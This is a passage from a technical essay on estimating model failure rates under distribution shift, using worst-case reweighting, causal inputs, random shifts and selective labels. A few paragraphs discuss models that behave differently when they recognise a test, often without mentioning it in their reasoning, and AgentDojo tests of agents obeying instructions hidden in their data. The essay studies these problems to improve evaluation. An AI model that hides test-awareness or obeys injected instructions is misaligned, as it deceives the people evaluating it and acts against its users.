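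Suppose that adults and children each send half of a chatbot's test prompts, that the representation doesn't distinguish the two groups, and that the model fails on 2% of the adults' prompts and 10% of the children's. The average failure rate is 6%. If children send 90% of the prompts after release, the true rate rises to 9.2%, but the estimate stays at 6% because the distribution of the representation hasn't changed. Here $\sigma$ is 0.24, $\nu$ is 1, $C_Y$ is 0.17, $C_D$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is 1. Their product is the missing 3.2 percentage points. The writer's age explains less than 3% of the variation in losses ($C_Y^2$), and few experts would guess from that figure that an estimate that leaves age out misses about a third of the failures.

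A tester who knows nothing about how $U$ relates to the loss must set $\rho$ and $C_Y$ to 1, which raises the worst case to 25%. With no visible shift, the formula then matches the one for a set that lets everything shift, and the result depends only on the average failure rate and the size of the shift. So the bound is useful only if the tester has some way to choose smaller values.

### Guessing the strength of what is missing

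Lin and colleagues choose the unknown terms by benchmarking. The tester hides some information on purpose and calculates what $\rho$, $C_Y$ and $C_D$ would have been for that information. In two of their datasets, they compared a representation based on word lists with a richer one from a neural network called MPNet, and treated the richer one as complete. If no richer representation exists, as with a large language model, the tester can remove features from the current one instead. Either way, the tester still has to assume that the variables nobody has named matter about as much as the ones hidden on purpose.

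Their training experiments give some idea of how much the right value varies. They trained models to minimise the worst case, using a range of assumed values for the product $\rho C_YC_D$, and measured the true performance on the new source. When the assumed value is zero, the method is the same as the standard correction.

In EmoBank, a dataset of sentences that annotators rated as positive or negative, the shift was in what the writers had intended, which the annotators could only infer. Performance was best when the product was about 0.8. For hate speech comments, where the old source was Reddit and the new one was the social network Gab, performance was best when the product was about 0.06. Values above these made performance worse. The two best values differ by a factor of about 13, so a default setting would suit at most one of the datasets.

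Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and office products, using artificial labels computed from ten known features of the text. They hid a random selection of the features in each of 100 runs, so they knew the true strength of the missing variables. Their method's advantage over the standard correction grew with that strength. This confirms that the mathematics works when someone supplies the right values, but supplying them is the difficult part in practice.

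For evaluation, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and two sets of competition mathematics problems. The old source was MATH, a well-known benchmark, and the new source was MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of MATH problems. Some alterations change only surface details such as the numbers, and others change the logic. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both kinds, and more so for the problems with changed logic. As the researchers raised the assumed strength of the missing variables, the worst-case estimate eventually reached the true figure.

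That last result is weak evidence for the bound. Any estimate that grows steadily with an assumed number will match the true value for some choice of that number, and Lin and colleagues found the right choice by using the answers from the new source, which a tester doesn't have before release.

For the problems with changed logic, representations based on word lists and older language models mostly showed almost no difference from the originals, with $\nu^2$ close to 1. GPT-4.1 showed a much larger difference and was also the least affected by missing variables. A tester who relies on word lists or an older model may therefore conclude that nothing has changed when the problems have become much harder.

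### Why text is harder than a patient record

Clinicians can go through the columns of a patient record, say what each one means, and mark the ones they expect to change. A prompt isn't divided this way, so someone has to invent the variables, such as topic, tone, and the writer's purpose, and the list has no natural end.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) presents a method for tracing a drop in performance to particular variables. To use it on text, somebody must first reduce the text to a short list of numbers or a set of interpretable concepts. No expert can say which of the numbers will change next year. Concepts are easier to discuss, but a program usually has to detect them, and the program's mistakes make the worst case look better than it is.

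Suppose that people in distress send 100 of 1,000 requests, and that the model fails on 20% of their requests and 1% of the others. A classifier flags 70 of the 100, plus 45 requests from other people. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's failures, the failure rate among flagged requests is 12.6%. At a share of 10%, the tester therefore reports 12.6% instead of 20%, which understates the failure rate by more than a third even though the experts named the right variable.

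*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that words and pixels often contain most of the information needed to determine the correct answer, while tables tend to lack important columns. This seems right for deciding whether a review is positive, but less convincing for deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, because the same question about drug doses may come from a nurse or a child.

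### Variables that never change during testing

In the mathematics experiment, Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems during training, but not the altered ones. If they are right, an expert could easily list "seen in training" as a variable, but no reweighting of the original problems could show how the model does on unseen ones. The bound also assumes that every kind of new case could have appeared among the old ones, and that assumption would fail.

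A worst-case test gives no warning when this happens. Let $B$ be a listed variable with the same value in every test case. Knowing $B$ then adds nothing to the prediction of the loss, so $\mu(W,B)=\mu(W)$ and

$$R_\alpha(W,B)=R_\alpha(W)$$

at every share. The tester can truthfully list $B$ among the variables that were allowed to shift, and readers may take the unchanged figure as a sign that $B$ doesn't matter.

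Suppose a developer tests an AI agent that looks for security holes, and runs every test on a sealed network with invented companies. The experts list whether the network is sealed or live as a variable that will change. But reweighting the test runs can't produce a live one, so the resulting worst case doesn't cover what the agent would do with access to real companies. The same action can also do more harm on a live network, because a break-in there affects a real company.

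The developer can also record the wrong value for a variable. If somebody has connected the test network to the internet by mistake, some of the runs marked "sealed" are live, and the test itself can do damage. A list of variables won't prevent this, but checking the connection before each run might.

Whether the model thinks it is being tested is harder to handle, because the developer can't set it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists models behaving differently when they detect a test as one reason that test results mislead. If a model recognises every test, the developer has no test cases in which it thinks it isn't being tested.

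If the model recognises only some of the tests, the developer can try to separate the runs by reading its written reasoning, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the model mentions a test in 200 and misbehaves in two of those (1%), and it misbehaves in 24 of the other 800 (3%). If it also recognised the test in 400 of those 800 and misbehaved in four of them (1%), the other 20 cases came from the 400 runs it took to be real, a rate of 5%. Using 3% as the estimate for real use would then be too low. The runs it recognises may also differ in other ways, such as having less realistic prompts, so even a perfect record of what the model believed wouldn't be enough to estimate the rate in real use.

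Simple data about people can have the same gap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, used US census records to predict whether people had jobs. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was correct for 66% of the general population. Training a new model on more people, of all ages, raised this to 73%. In another experiment, the training data included older people but too many young ones, and reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

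These experiments concern training, but test data have the same limits. Age was a column in both datasets, and any expert would have listed it, but the results depended on whether the data contained anyone over 25. Before running a worst-case test, a tester should therefore count the cases at each value of every listed variable. If a value that will occur in use has no cases, someone has to collect or build them. Attackers may look for such values.

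### When the relation to the outcome changes

Experts can also list the right variables, with plenty of cases at every value, and still get an error estimate that is too low. Suppose a model's error rate at one hospital is 5% for younger patients and 10% for older ones, and a fifth of the patients are older. At a new hospital, four-fifths are older, as the experts predicted, but patients in the same age group also have different outcomes there, which raises the error rates to 8% and 15%.

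The model's average error rises from 6% to 13.6%. Reweighting the old data to match the new age mix exactly gives an estimate of 9%. A worst-case test over age can't return more than 10%, whatever the share of older patients, because 10% is the error rate for older patients in the old data.

Cai and colleagues offer a way to split such a rise into parts once some labelled data from the new place exist. Let $\mu_P(x)$ and $\mu_Q(x)$ be the conditional losses in the old and new places. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

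$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The change in loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P]}_{\text{more of the hard, familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q-\mu_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q]}_{\text{less familiar cases}}.$$

In the example, younger and older patients each make up half of the shared distribution.

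| Mix of patients | Error rates used | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | Old | 6% |
| Shared | Old | 7.5% |
| Shared | New | 11.5% |
| New hospital | New | 13.6% |

The three steps are 1.5, 4.0 and 2.1 points, so the changed relation accounts for just over half of the rise. To estimate these figures from real data, the tester trains a classifier to guess which place each case came from. If each place supplies the same number of cases, the tester weights each case from the old place in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from the new one, and vice versa. The cases whose origin is hardest to guess therefore count the most.

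The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome can appear to change between populations because a variable is missing. Cai and colleagues removed education from the census records and trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland, who tend to be more educated. Their method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a changed relation, since people who match on the remaining variables have different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model that included education was correct for 70% of people in Maryland. Part of this nine-point gain probably came from education being a useful predictor everywhere, so the gain doesn't measure only the effect of removing the shift.

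### How often the relation changes

Liu and colleagues applied this method to natural shifts in tabular data on income, public coverage, mobility, taxi trips and road accidents. They looked at 169 pairs of old and new sources in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of the pairs, a changed relation caused over half of the drop. (Their introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same finding.) The table shows the seven examples they examined most closely, including one they constructed by changing the mix of ages.

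| Data and shift | Drop in accuracy | Part due to a changed relation | Link between old and new accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
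| Public coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column compares many versions of 22 kinds of model. Where the relation changed a lot, a model's accuracy on the old data poorly predicted its accuracy on the new data.

This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on a list of inputs. In the taxi example, the method attributes none of the drop to a different mix of trips, so even someone who forecast the new mix perfectly would have predicted no drop.

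These figures shouldn't be applied to every kind of shift. The five examples with the largest changes in the relation all involve moving a model to another place. In the one natural shift over time, changes in the relation accounted for little of the drop. Liu and colleagues also looked at standard benchmarks where the new group is a demographic minority, such as one where a model is trained on white men and tested on women who aren't white. These models did almost as well on the new group as models trained on it. A worst-case test over age, sex and race may therefore be fairly dependable while a model is used in the same place, but much less so when a company sells it in another country.

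An expert might still have foreseen some of these changes. An automated search comparing California and Puerto Rico found that the relation differed most for people with degrees who worked in fields such as management, business and education. An economist could have guessed that such jobs pay differently in the two places. But the economist would then be predicting new outcomes, and couldn't tell from California's records how large the difference is.

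In the 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the study to eight datasets and again found that changes in the relation between inputs and outcome were the most common kind of shift. Models trained for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and their performance depended more on model type and settings than on the uncertainty set or its radius. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, describes the central difficulty as the old data possibly containing little information about the new relation. Its method uses a language model's knowledge of what each column means, along with background information about the place, to try to supply what is missing.

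Removing visible differences between two sources can make this problem worse. Cai and colleagues studied a network for satellite images that was trained to represent old and new images in ways a classifier couldn't tell apart. This reduced the loss from unfamiliar representations, but the relation between the representation and the correct label changed more, and the network did no better on new images than an ordinary one. A tester who uses such a representation as $W$ would see little shift and might wrongly expect little loss.

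### Whether causal knowledge helps

Experts usually choose variables based on their understanding of what causes what, and many researchers hope that causal relations will remain stable when other things change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this hope on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

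For each task, they sorted the available inputs with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They counted an input as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input. They counted it as arguably causal if it plausibly affects the outcome or if the effect may run in both directions. In the diabetes task, four of the 25 inputs were causal, including education and former smoking. Seventeen were at least arguably causal, including those four as well as obesity and diet. Six were likely effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

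They then trained models on each selection and tested them in another place or population. In all 16 tasks, models with every input were more accurate in the new setting than models with only causal inputs. The causal models also didn't lose less accuracy in the move. Adding likely effects of the outcome to the causal inputs improved accuracy there, and the broader selection did better than the strict one.

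Some of this was predictable. In theory, causal prediction has the lowest worst-case error when the inputs may change without limit but the way the causes produce the outcome stays the same. Natural shifts are often milder, and a model that discards useful inputs then loses accuracy for protection it doesn't need. The strict selections also left out a great many inputs, keeping only five of 7,491 for hospital mortality.

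*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that Nastl and Hardt never checked whether the relation between the causal inputs and the outcome was stable. The relation changed for several of those inputs, while some non-causal inputs stayed reliable. This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of causal theory, though Nastl and Hardt themselves concluded that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. The objection also gives more reason to doubt that experts can name the variables that matter, because an expert may be right that education affects the risk of diabetes without knowing whether the effect is the same in two populations.

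The study is only indirectly relevant to lists for worst-case tests, because Nastl and Hardt chose inputs for a model to use, whereas a tester chooses inputs whose distribution may change. A clinician who expects doctors to diagnose high blood pressure more often next year may be right, and should list that diagnosis even if the model benefits from using it. But a tester who fixes some variables to isolate one mechanism must make the same kind of causal claim as Nastl and Hardt did, and their results on 16 tasks are a reason to doubt that everything else will stay the same.

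### Lists made by a search

A program, rather than an expert, could choose the variables. Nastl and Hardt tried algorithms that look for causes in the data, but these either failed to run or chose inputs that did no better than the broader human selection.

Programs have more to offer when they examine the model itself. Liu (2025), in *An Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts Enhances Trustworthy AI*, a set of slides, gives fuller results from the income experiment of Blanchet and colleagues, in which a search ranked inputs by how small a change did serious damage. These were the five most sensitive inputs for each of two models:

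| Neural network, 82% accurate | Logistic regression, 83% accurate |
|---|---|
| Race: American Indian | Occupation: farm worker |
| Household role: adopted son | Race: American Indian |
| Occupation: chef or cook | Household role: lives in non-institutional group housing |
| Household role: grandchild | Occupation: healthcare worker |
| Household role: lives in an institution | Household role: grandchild |

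The models perform the same task with nearly the same accuracy, but their lists share only two inputs. The variables that matter therefore depend partly on the model, and an economist couldn't have predicted the difference from knowledge of incomes alone. Many of these inputs describe small groups, so chance may have strongly affected their exact order. The search results also weren't compared with a list from experts, so it's unclear how many of these inputs experts would have named.

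Liu also describes a version for chatbots, which measures the size of a change by its effect on a prompt's meaning and length. The rankings of eight open models varied with the kind of change and the error limit. Mistral-7B did very well on harmless questions but much worse at refusing harmful ones. Developers can use this version without listing variables, but they can't learn from it which property of the prompts to watch.

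People still have to interpret what a search finds. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* observes that most earlier work only detected shifts, and assumed a human operator would understand them and respond appropriately. An expert who sees "adopted son" near the top of a ranking may recognise a quirk of the data or invent a story to explain it.

None of these studies recorded the shifts experts expected and later checked whether the experts were right. The method of Cai and colleagues could be used to score such predictions, because it works just as well with $W$ in place of all the inputs. Clinicians would list the variables they expected to shift before a model reached a new hospital. Once the hospital had labelled data, a statistician would calculate how much of the drop in performance came from changes in the listed variables. In the two-hospital example, a list containing only age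 would account for 3.6 points of the 7.6-point drop.

For a fair comparison, the same exercise should include two other lists of the same length, one from a search that had seen only the old data and one chosen at random, because a long enough list will include the right variable by luck. It would also need many hospitals, because a single site can't show whether a clinician who named the right variable understood the setting or guessed.

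## Whether the worst-case figure estimates risk in deployment

Even if experts have named the right variables, the worst-case failure rate is not guaranteed to predict the failure rate after release or to be a ceiling on it. If the developer in the language example reports a worst-case rate of 6% at a share of 20%, a customer or regulator will probably read 6% as a forecast, or at least as a ceiling.

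### Three different numbers

Three quantities are easily confused. People care about the expected loss in deployment, $L=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$, where $Q$ is the distribution the model will meet there. The worst-case risk, $R_\alpha$, is the highest expected loss over the uncertainty set. Because the test set is finite, a careful tester also reports an upper confidence limit for $R_\alpha$.

If half of all requests after release are in languages other than English, and nothing else changes, the deployed failure rate is 3.5%, compared with a worst-case risk of 6%. The 6% figure comes from 12 failures among 200 non-English requests, and its upper 95% confidence limit is about 9.6%.

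The worst-case risk is a ceiling on the deployed loss if the deployment lies in the uncertainty set. For a set over $W$, no value of $W$ may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common, and the conditional loss has to stay the same. Even then, the two numbers are equal only if the deployment happens to be the worst distribution in the set. If $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the conditional losses given $W$ before and after release, the gap is

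$$R_\alpha-L=\underbrace{R_\alpha-\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_P(W)]}_{\text{slack}}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q(W)-\mu_P(W)]}_{\text{change in conditional loss}}.$$

The slack is the worst-case figure minus the average loss under the new mix of $W$ if the conditional loss had not changed. It is never negative while the mix stays within the allowed size, so the figure still bounds the deployed loss if the conditional loss rises on average by less than the slack. In the example of two hospitals with different age mixes, the worst-case figure over age at a share of 20% was 10%. The new mix at the old error rates gave 9%, which left one point of slack. But the error rates rose by 4.6 points on average, so the deployed rate was 13.6%.

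A confidence limit allows only for sampling error. Suppose that half of the chatbot's requests after release are non-English, but in languages on which it fails 15% of the time. The deployed failure rate is then 8%, which is above the worst-case risk of 6% but below the confidence limit of 9.6%. The limit is high enough only by luck, because a larger test would have lowered it. If the developer had tested ten times as many requests and found the same failure rates, the limit would have been about 7%, which is below the deployed rate.

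### Setting the size of the shift

The share determines how much slack there is, and it can be chosen in several ways. Li and colleagues based theirs on a group that a hospital wanted to protect, which made up 5% of the warfarin patients. Choosing the share this way sets a requirement that no group of that size should fare badly, but it doesn't predict how the mix of patients will change. It also assumes that members of the group after release will resemble those in the test data.

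A limit on acceptable loss also determines a share. With a limit of 3%, the language model's certificate of robustness is 50%, so the limit holds as long as no group of languages becomes more than twice as common. Somebody still has to judge whether non-English requests could rise from 20% to more than 40% of the total, but a product manager can discuss that question more easily than a bare value of $\alpha$.

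Of these starting points, only past shifts contain evidence about future shifts. If a developer has measured the shift at 19 earlier sites, and the next site is like another random draw from the same collection, the chance that its shift is larger than all 19 is at most one in 20. This bound applies to the size of the shift in $W$, not to the loss, because the conditional loss may also change.

To allow for that, the developer can find the largest share at which the figure would have covered the actual loss at each earlier site, and use the smallest of these shares. In the language example, that share is 25% for an earlier site with a 5% failure rate. No share would cover a rate of 8%, because the figure never exceeds 6%, so language alone cannot account for what happened at a site with that rate. If all 19 losses came from the model under test, the developer could report the largest of them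 instead. Calibrating the share helps when the losses came from older models and the new one has not been released anywhere, but it assumes that the new model doesn't need a smaller share than the old ones did.

### Small groups and few events

Smaller shares give more protection, but they leave fewer cases to measure. If $v$ is the variance of the loss within the worst group, the standard error from $n$ test cases is roughly

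$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{\alpha n}}.$$

For a test set of 10,000 cases and a worst group with a 10% failure rate, the 95% margin of error grows as follows:

| Share α | Cases in the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1% | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 19 points |

Cutting the share to a tenth therefore requires ten times as much test data for the same precision. The table also assumes that the tester has found the worst group, which gets harder as the group shrinks.

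When the outcome is rare, even a large group can have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. Their data included 24,638 patients aged 18 to 29, but only 0.69% of them died, so the quarter of the data they kept for testing had about 40 deaths in this age group. The model's AUROC for the group was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.80.

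### Shifts as random changes

The worst-case figure describes a shift concentrated on the model's weaknesses, and there is often no reason to expect such a shift in deployment. When a hospital's catchment area, staff and equipment all change a little, some changes make the model's task harder and others make it easier. In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) therefore treat the shift as random. They divide the population into many small pieces of equal size and multiply the frequency of each piece by an independent random weight.

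This makes a large difference. Whatever the weights $w$ are, the change in the expected loss is their covariance with the loss, which has a simple upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\mathrm{cov}_P(w,\ell)\le \mathrm{sd}(w)\,\mathrm{sd}(\ell).$$

A worst-case search aligns the weights with the losses, so the change reaches its limit. With random weights on $M$ pieces, the effects mostly cancel out, and the typical change is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M$.

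Suppose a model fails on 6% of cases, so that $\mathrm{sd}(\ell)$ is 0.237. There are 400 pieces, 24 of them made up entirely of failures, and the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If the weights are random, the failure rate will be within about 2.3 points of 6% in 95% of draws. If weights with the same standard deviation are chosen to emphasize the failures, the rate rises to 30%.

A tester can estimate the strength of the random shift from data. If the tester knows the true averages of some variables in the wider population, then without a shift the test set's averages should differ from them only by sampling error, which for 10,000 cases is about 0.01 standard deviations. If the typical difference is 0.05 standard deviations, the tester should make the usual confidence interval for the failure rate five times as wide. When no such averages are known, Jeong and Rothenhäusler use the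 disagreement between several valid estimates of the same quantity from one dataset. In their simulations, intervals widened this way contained the true value much more often than ordinary ones. When one of eight estimates was invalid because it ignored a confounder, the intervals became too wide.

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tests intervals of this kind against real shifts. It uses two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites in total. For each pair of sites that ran the same experiment, it takes the full data from one site but only the participants' characteristics, such as age and education, from the other. It then builds a 95% interval for the other site's result and counts how often the interval contains that result.

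Intervals that assumed no shift contained the result too rarely. Correcting for participants' characteristics didn't solve this and sometimes made coverage worse, because the corrected intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Worst-case intervals reached 95% coverage, but they were much wider than necessary, and Jin and colleagues had set their width using data that an analyst would not normally have.

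Their own method uses the visible shift to predict the invisible one. It measures how far the new site's average for each of $d$ characteristics lies from the old one, in standard deviations, and combines the distances:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[x_j]-\mathbb{E}_P[x_j]\big)^2}{\mathrm{var}_P(x_j)}}.$$

It then assumes that the part of the result that the characteristics don't explain has shifted by at most $t$ of its own standard deviations. These intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much shorter than the worst-case intervals.

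Differences in units partly explain why that may seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a changed relation to the outcome causes most of the large drops in accuracy between places. Suppose that the listed variables explain little of a model's errors, so that the explained part of the loss has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the unexplained part has one of 0.235. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the explained part then changes the failure rate by 0.3 points, while a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in the unexplained part changes it by 1.2 points.

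Jin and colleagues measured the effects of experimental treatments, so their coverage rates don't carry over directly to a model's errors. The theory behind their bound relies partly on random assignment to treatment, which a shift between sites doesn't affect. A model's errors may have no such stable component. If they don't, the same theory implies that the unexplained part will stay within $t$ only about two-thirds of the time, so a tester would need an interval about twice as wide. The worst-case intervals in the comparison also allowed any shift in what the characteristics left undetermined, so the study provides little evidence about narrower sets chosen by experts.

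Random shifts are a reasonable assumption when people try to keep conditions the same and many small things go wrong, as in these replications. The assumption is poor when a hospital starts a screening programme, when a study recruits students in one place and middle-aged people in another, or when somebody attacks the system. Its simplest version also implies that a model will do better at a new site about as often as it does worse, but developers tune a model to its original source, so it usually makes more errors at a new site. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* describes intervals based on this assumption as valid on average over possible shifts, so an interval can still fail at a particular hospital.

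Small groups are a problem here too, because their averages vary more from site to site. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) show in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* that this variation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{P(\text{group})}$. With a shift of the strength used above, the overall failure rate typically changes by 1.2 points, while the rate in a group that makes up 5% of cases and fails 10% of the time typically changes by 6.7 points. Collecting more test cases at the old site makes the estimate of its rate more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between the two sites' rates.

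### A known destination without outcomes

Often the developer knows where the model will be deployed and can get records from there, though not yet the outcomes. The developer can then see the new mix of patients and doesn't need to search over possible mixes. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate the deployed loss in this situation, allowing for the possibility that outcomes are also missing at the old site. For instance, a hospital has a patient's troponin level only if a doctor ordered the test. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels.

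Their estimator is the standard one that Lin and colleagues started from, with weights that also allow for the missing outcomes:

$$\hat L=\frac{1}{n_Q}\Big[\sum_{\text{new cases}}\hat\mu(x_i)\;+\sum_{\text{labelled old cases}}\frac{\hat g(x_i)}{\hat\pi(x_i)}\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $n_Q$ is the number of new cases, $g(x)$ is the probability that a case with features $x$ comes from the new site, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that it is an old case with a known outcome. The ratio $g(x)/\pi(x)$ is the number of new cases that each old case with a known outcome represents.

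Suppose that a model errs on 12% of older patients and 4% of younger ones. The old hospital has 500 of each, but it knows the outcomes of only 100 older and 400 younger patients. The new hospital has 800 older and 200 younger patients. The error rate among labelled patients is 5.6%. Correcting for the missing outcomes alone gives 8%, the true rate at the old hospital. In the full correction, each labelled older patient stands for eight new patients and each labelled younger one for half a patient, which gives 10.4%, the true rate at the new hospital. (The old patients without outcomes drop out of the ratio, so a tester can also estimate it by comparing the new patients directly with the labelled old ones.)

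Like other reweighting methods, the method assumes covariate shift and enough overlap between the two sites. Because some outcomes are missing, it also assumes that every kind of patient at the old site has some chance of a known outcome, and that among patients with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is known does not depend on what the outcome is.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model on one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In one experiment they kept the real patient records but simulated the outcomes, making older patients both riskier and less likely to have a known outcome. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its typical error was among the lowest, though at two hospitals a method that corrected for only one of the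 problems did about as well.

They then broke one assumption at a time in simulated data. The estimator stayed unbiased when some kinds of patient almost never had known outcomes, and it remained the most accurate of the four methods as the two sites overlapped less and less. Every method became more and more biased when an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and whether anyone recorded it, or when the relation between features and outcomes changed. A tester can at least partly check for the first two problems, but the data can't reveal the last two, where the estimator is weakest.

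This matters for the second experiment, which used real outcomes from four laboratory tests. The features were patients' demographics, admission details and type of unit. Doctors also order heart tests because of symptoms such as chest pain, and if these aren't among the features, whether a patient was tested probably does depend on what the result would be. For two of the tests, the new estimator gave a clearly higher error at some hospitals than a method that ignored the change in patients. Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the true error, because the untested patients have no results to check against.

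Records without outcomes are also useful in a worst-case test. Before release, the tester can use them to check whether any value of $W$ is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common at the new site, which shows whether the new mix lies within the set.

### Harm from a model chosen on the test data

Developers often use the same test data to choose a model and to report how safe it is. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), a preprint from the company Quantiphi Analytics, measures how misleading this can be under a shift. It covers safety routers, which send each request to one of several language models. Researchers compare a router with the best single model, and one major benchmark picks that model using the test data. A company deploying a model can't pick it this way because it doesn't have the test answers.

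Their main data were 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, taken from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. They counted a response as harmful if either of two AI judges labeled it harmful. They held out some categories for testing and used the rest for choosing and training.

| Models to choose from | Harm, best model chosen on the test categories | Harm, best model chosen on the other categories | Harm, router |
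|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With 44 models to choose from, there was always one that did no harm on the held-out categories, but someone choosing in advance would have picked a model that did harm 11.3% of the time. The router does worse than a model chosen with hindsight but slightly better than one chosen in advance.

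Some gap is inevitable, since the lowest of 44 results is low partly by chance. But when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random instead of by category, the gap was 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points for held-out categories. So most of the gap seems to come from the shift, because the model that is safest on some kinds of request isn't the safest on others. On AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in their data, holding out whole groups of tasks made the gap seven to nine times as large as random splits did.

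The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With two models, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 11.8 points depending on which categories were held out. Bhatti and Vaddina also tried seven other safety datasets, chosen by rules fixed in advance, and only three passed their preregistered statistical test.

The same bias affects worst-case figures. If a developer computes one for each of 44 models and releases the model with the lowest, that model's figure is probably too low. Recomputing the figure on fresh cases from the same source removes this bias. It doesn't solve the larger problem in *False Floors*, which is that another model may be safer on later requests.

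### Hard cases and poor models

A worst group may consist of cases that are hard for any model, as with the warfarin patients. For example, Pfohl and colleagues measured the hospital model's loss by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. Even a model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a higher cross-entropy in groups where deaths are more common. The third column of the table gives that model's loss, calculated from the death rates.

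| Age | Died in hospital | Loss from predicting the group's death rate | AUROC of the actual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.7% | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 0.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 1.8% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 2.5% | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 2.9% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 4.1% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Pfohl and colleagues found that the actual model's losses in each group followed the group's death rate, with few exceptions, and were essentially unrelated to the groups' rankings by AUROC or calibration. A search for the group with the highest loss will therefore pick the oldest patients and is likely to miss the youngest, although the model may be equally bad at predicting which patients in each group will die.

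One remedy, tried in training models, is to subtract from each group's loss the amount that its death rate alone explains. A tester can also run the worst-case search on the difference between two models' losses, $\ell_A-\ell_B$. If model B does much better on a group, the cases can't be impossibly hard. If both do badly, the tester still doesn't know whether they are.

Whether a better model was possible should not change the worst-case figure as an estimate of harm. A hospital that admits more very old patients will see more wrong predictions, and the patients will suffer the consequences either way. Whether a better model was possible does matter when deciding what to do about the result. Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods meant to help the worst-off group on five prediction tasks, and with few exceptions those methods did no better for any group. They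 suggest collecting data from more patients or taking more informative measurements instead.

### Counting how often the figure holds

The sepsis model's accuracy at a second hospital was close to its estimated worst case, and in the satellite-image study the model with the best worst-case figure later performed best. Neither result shows how often a worst-case figure holds. The sepsis result is one success in one attempt, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a method that works only 5% of the time. The satellite-image result is about ranking, and a ranking can be correct even if every model's deployed loss is above its worst-case figure.

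A regulator needs a coverage rate, the fraction of deployments in which the loss stays at or below the figure reported beforehand. Jin and colleagues calculated this kind of rate for the results of experiments, and their design could be adapted to models. Before a model was used at any new site, clinicians would register the chosen and fixed variables, the share and the measure of loss, and a statistician would register the resulting figure. The developer would then leave the model unchanged. Each site would determine the correct outcomes for a random sample of its cases. To avoid selective labels, the sample would include patients whom doctors wouldn't normally have tested.

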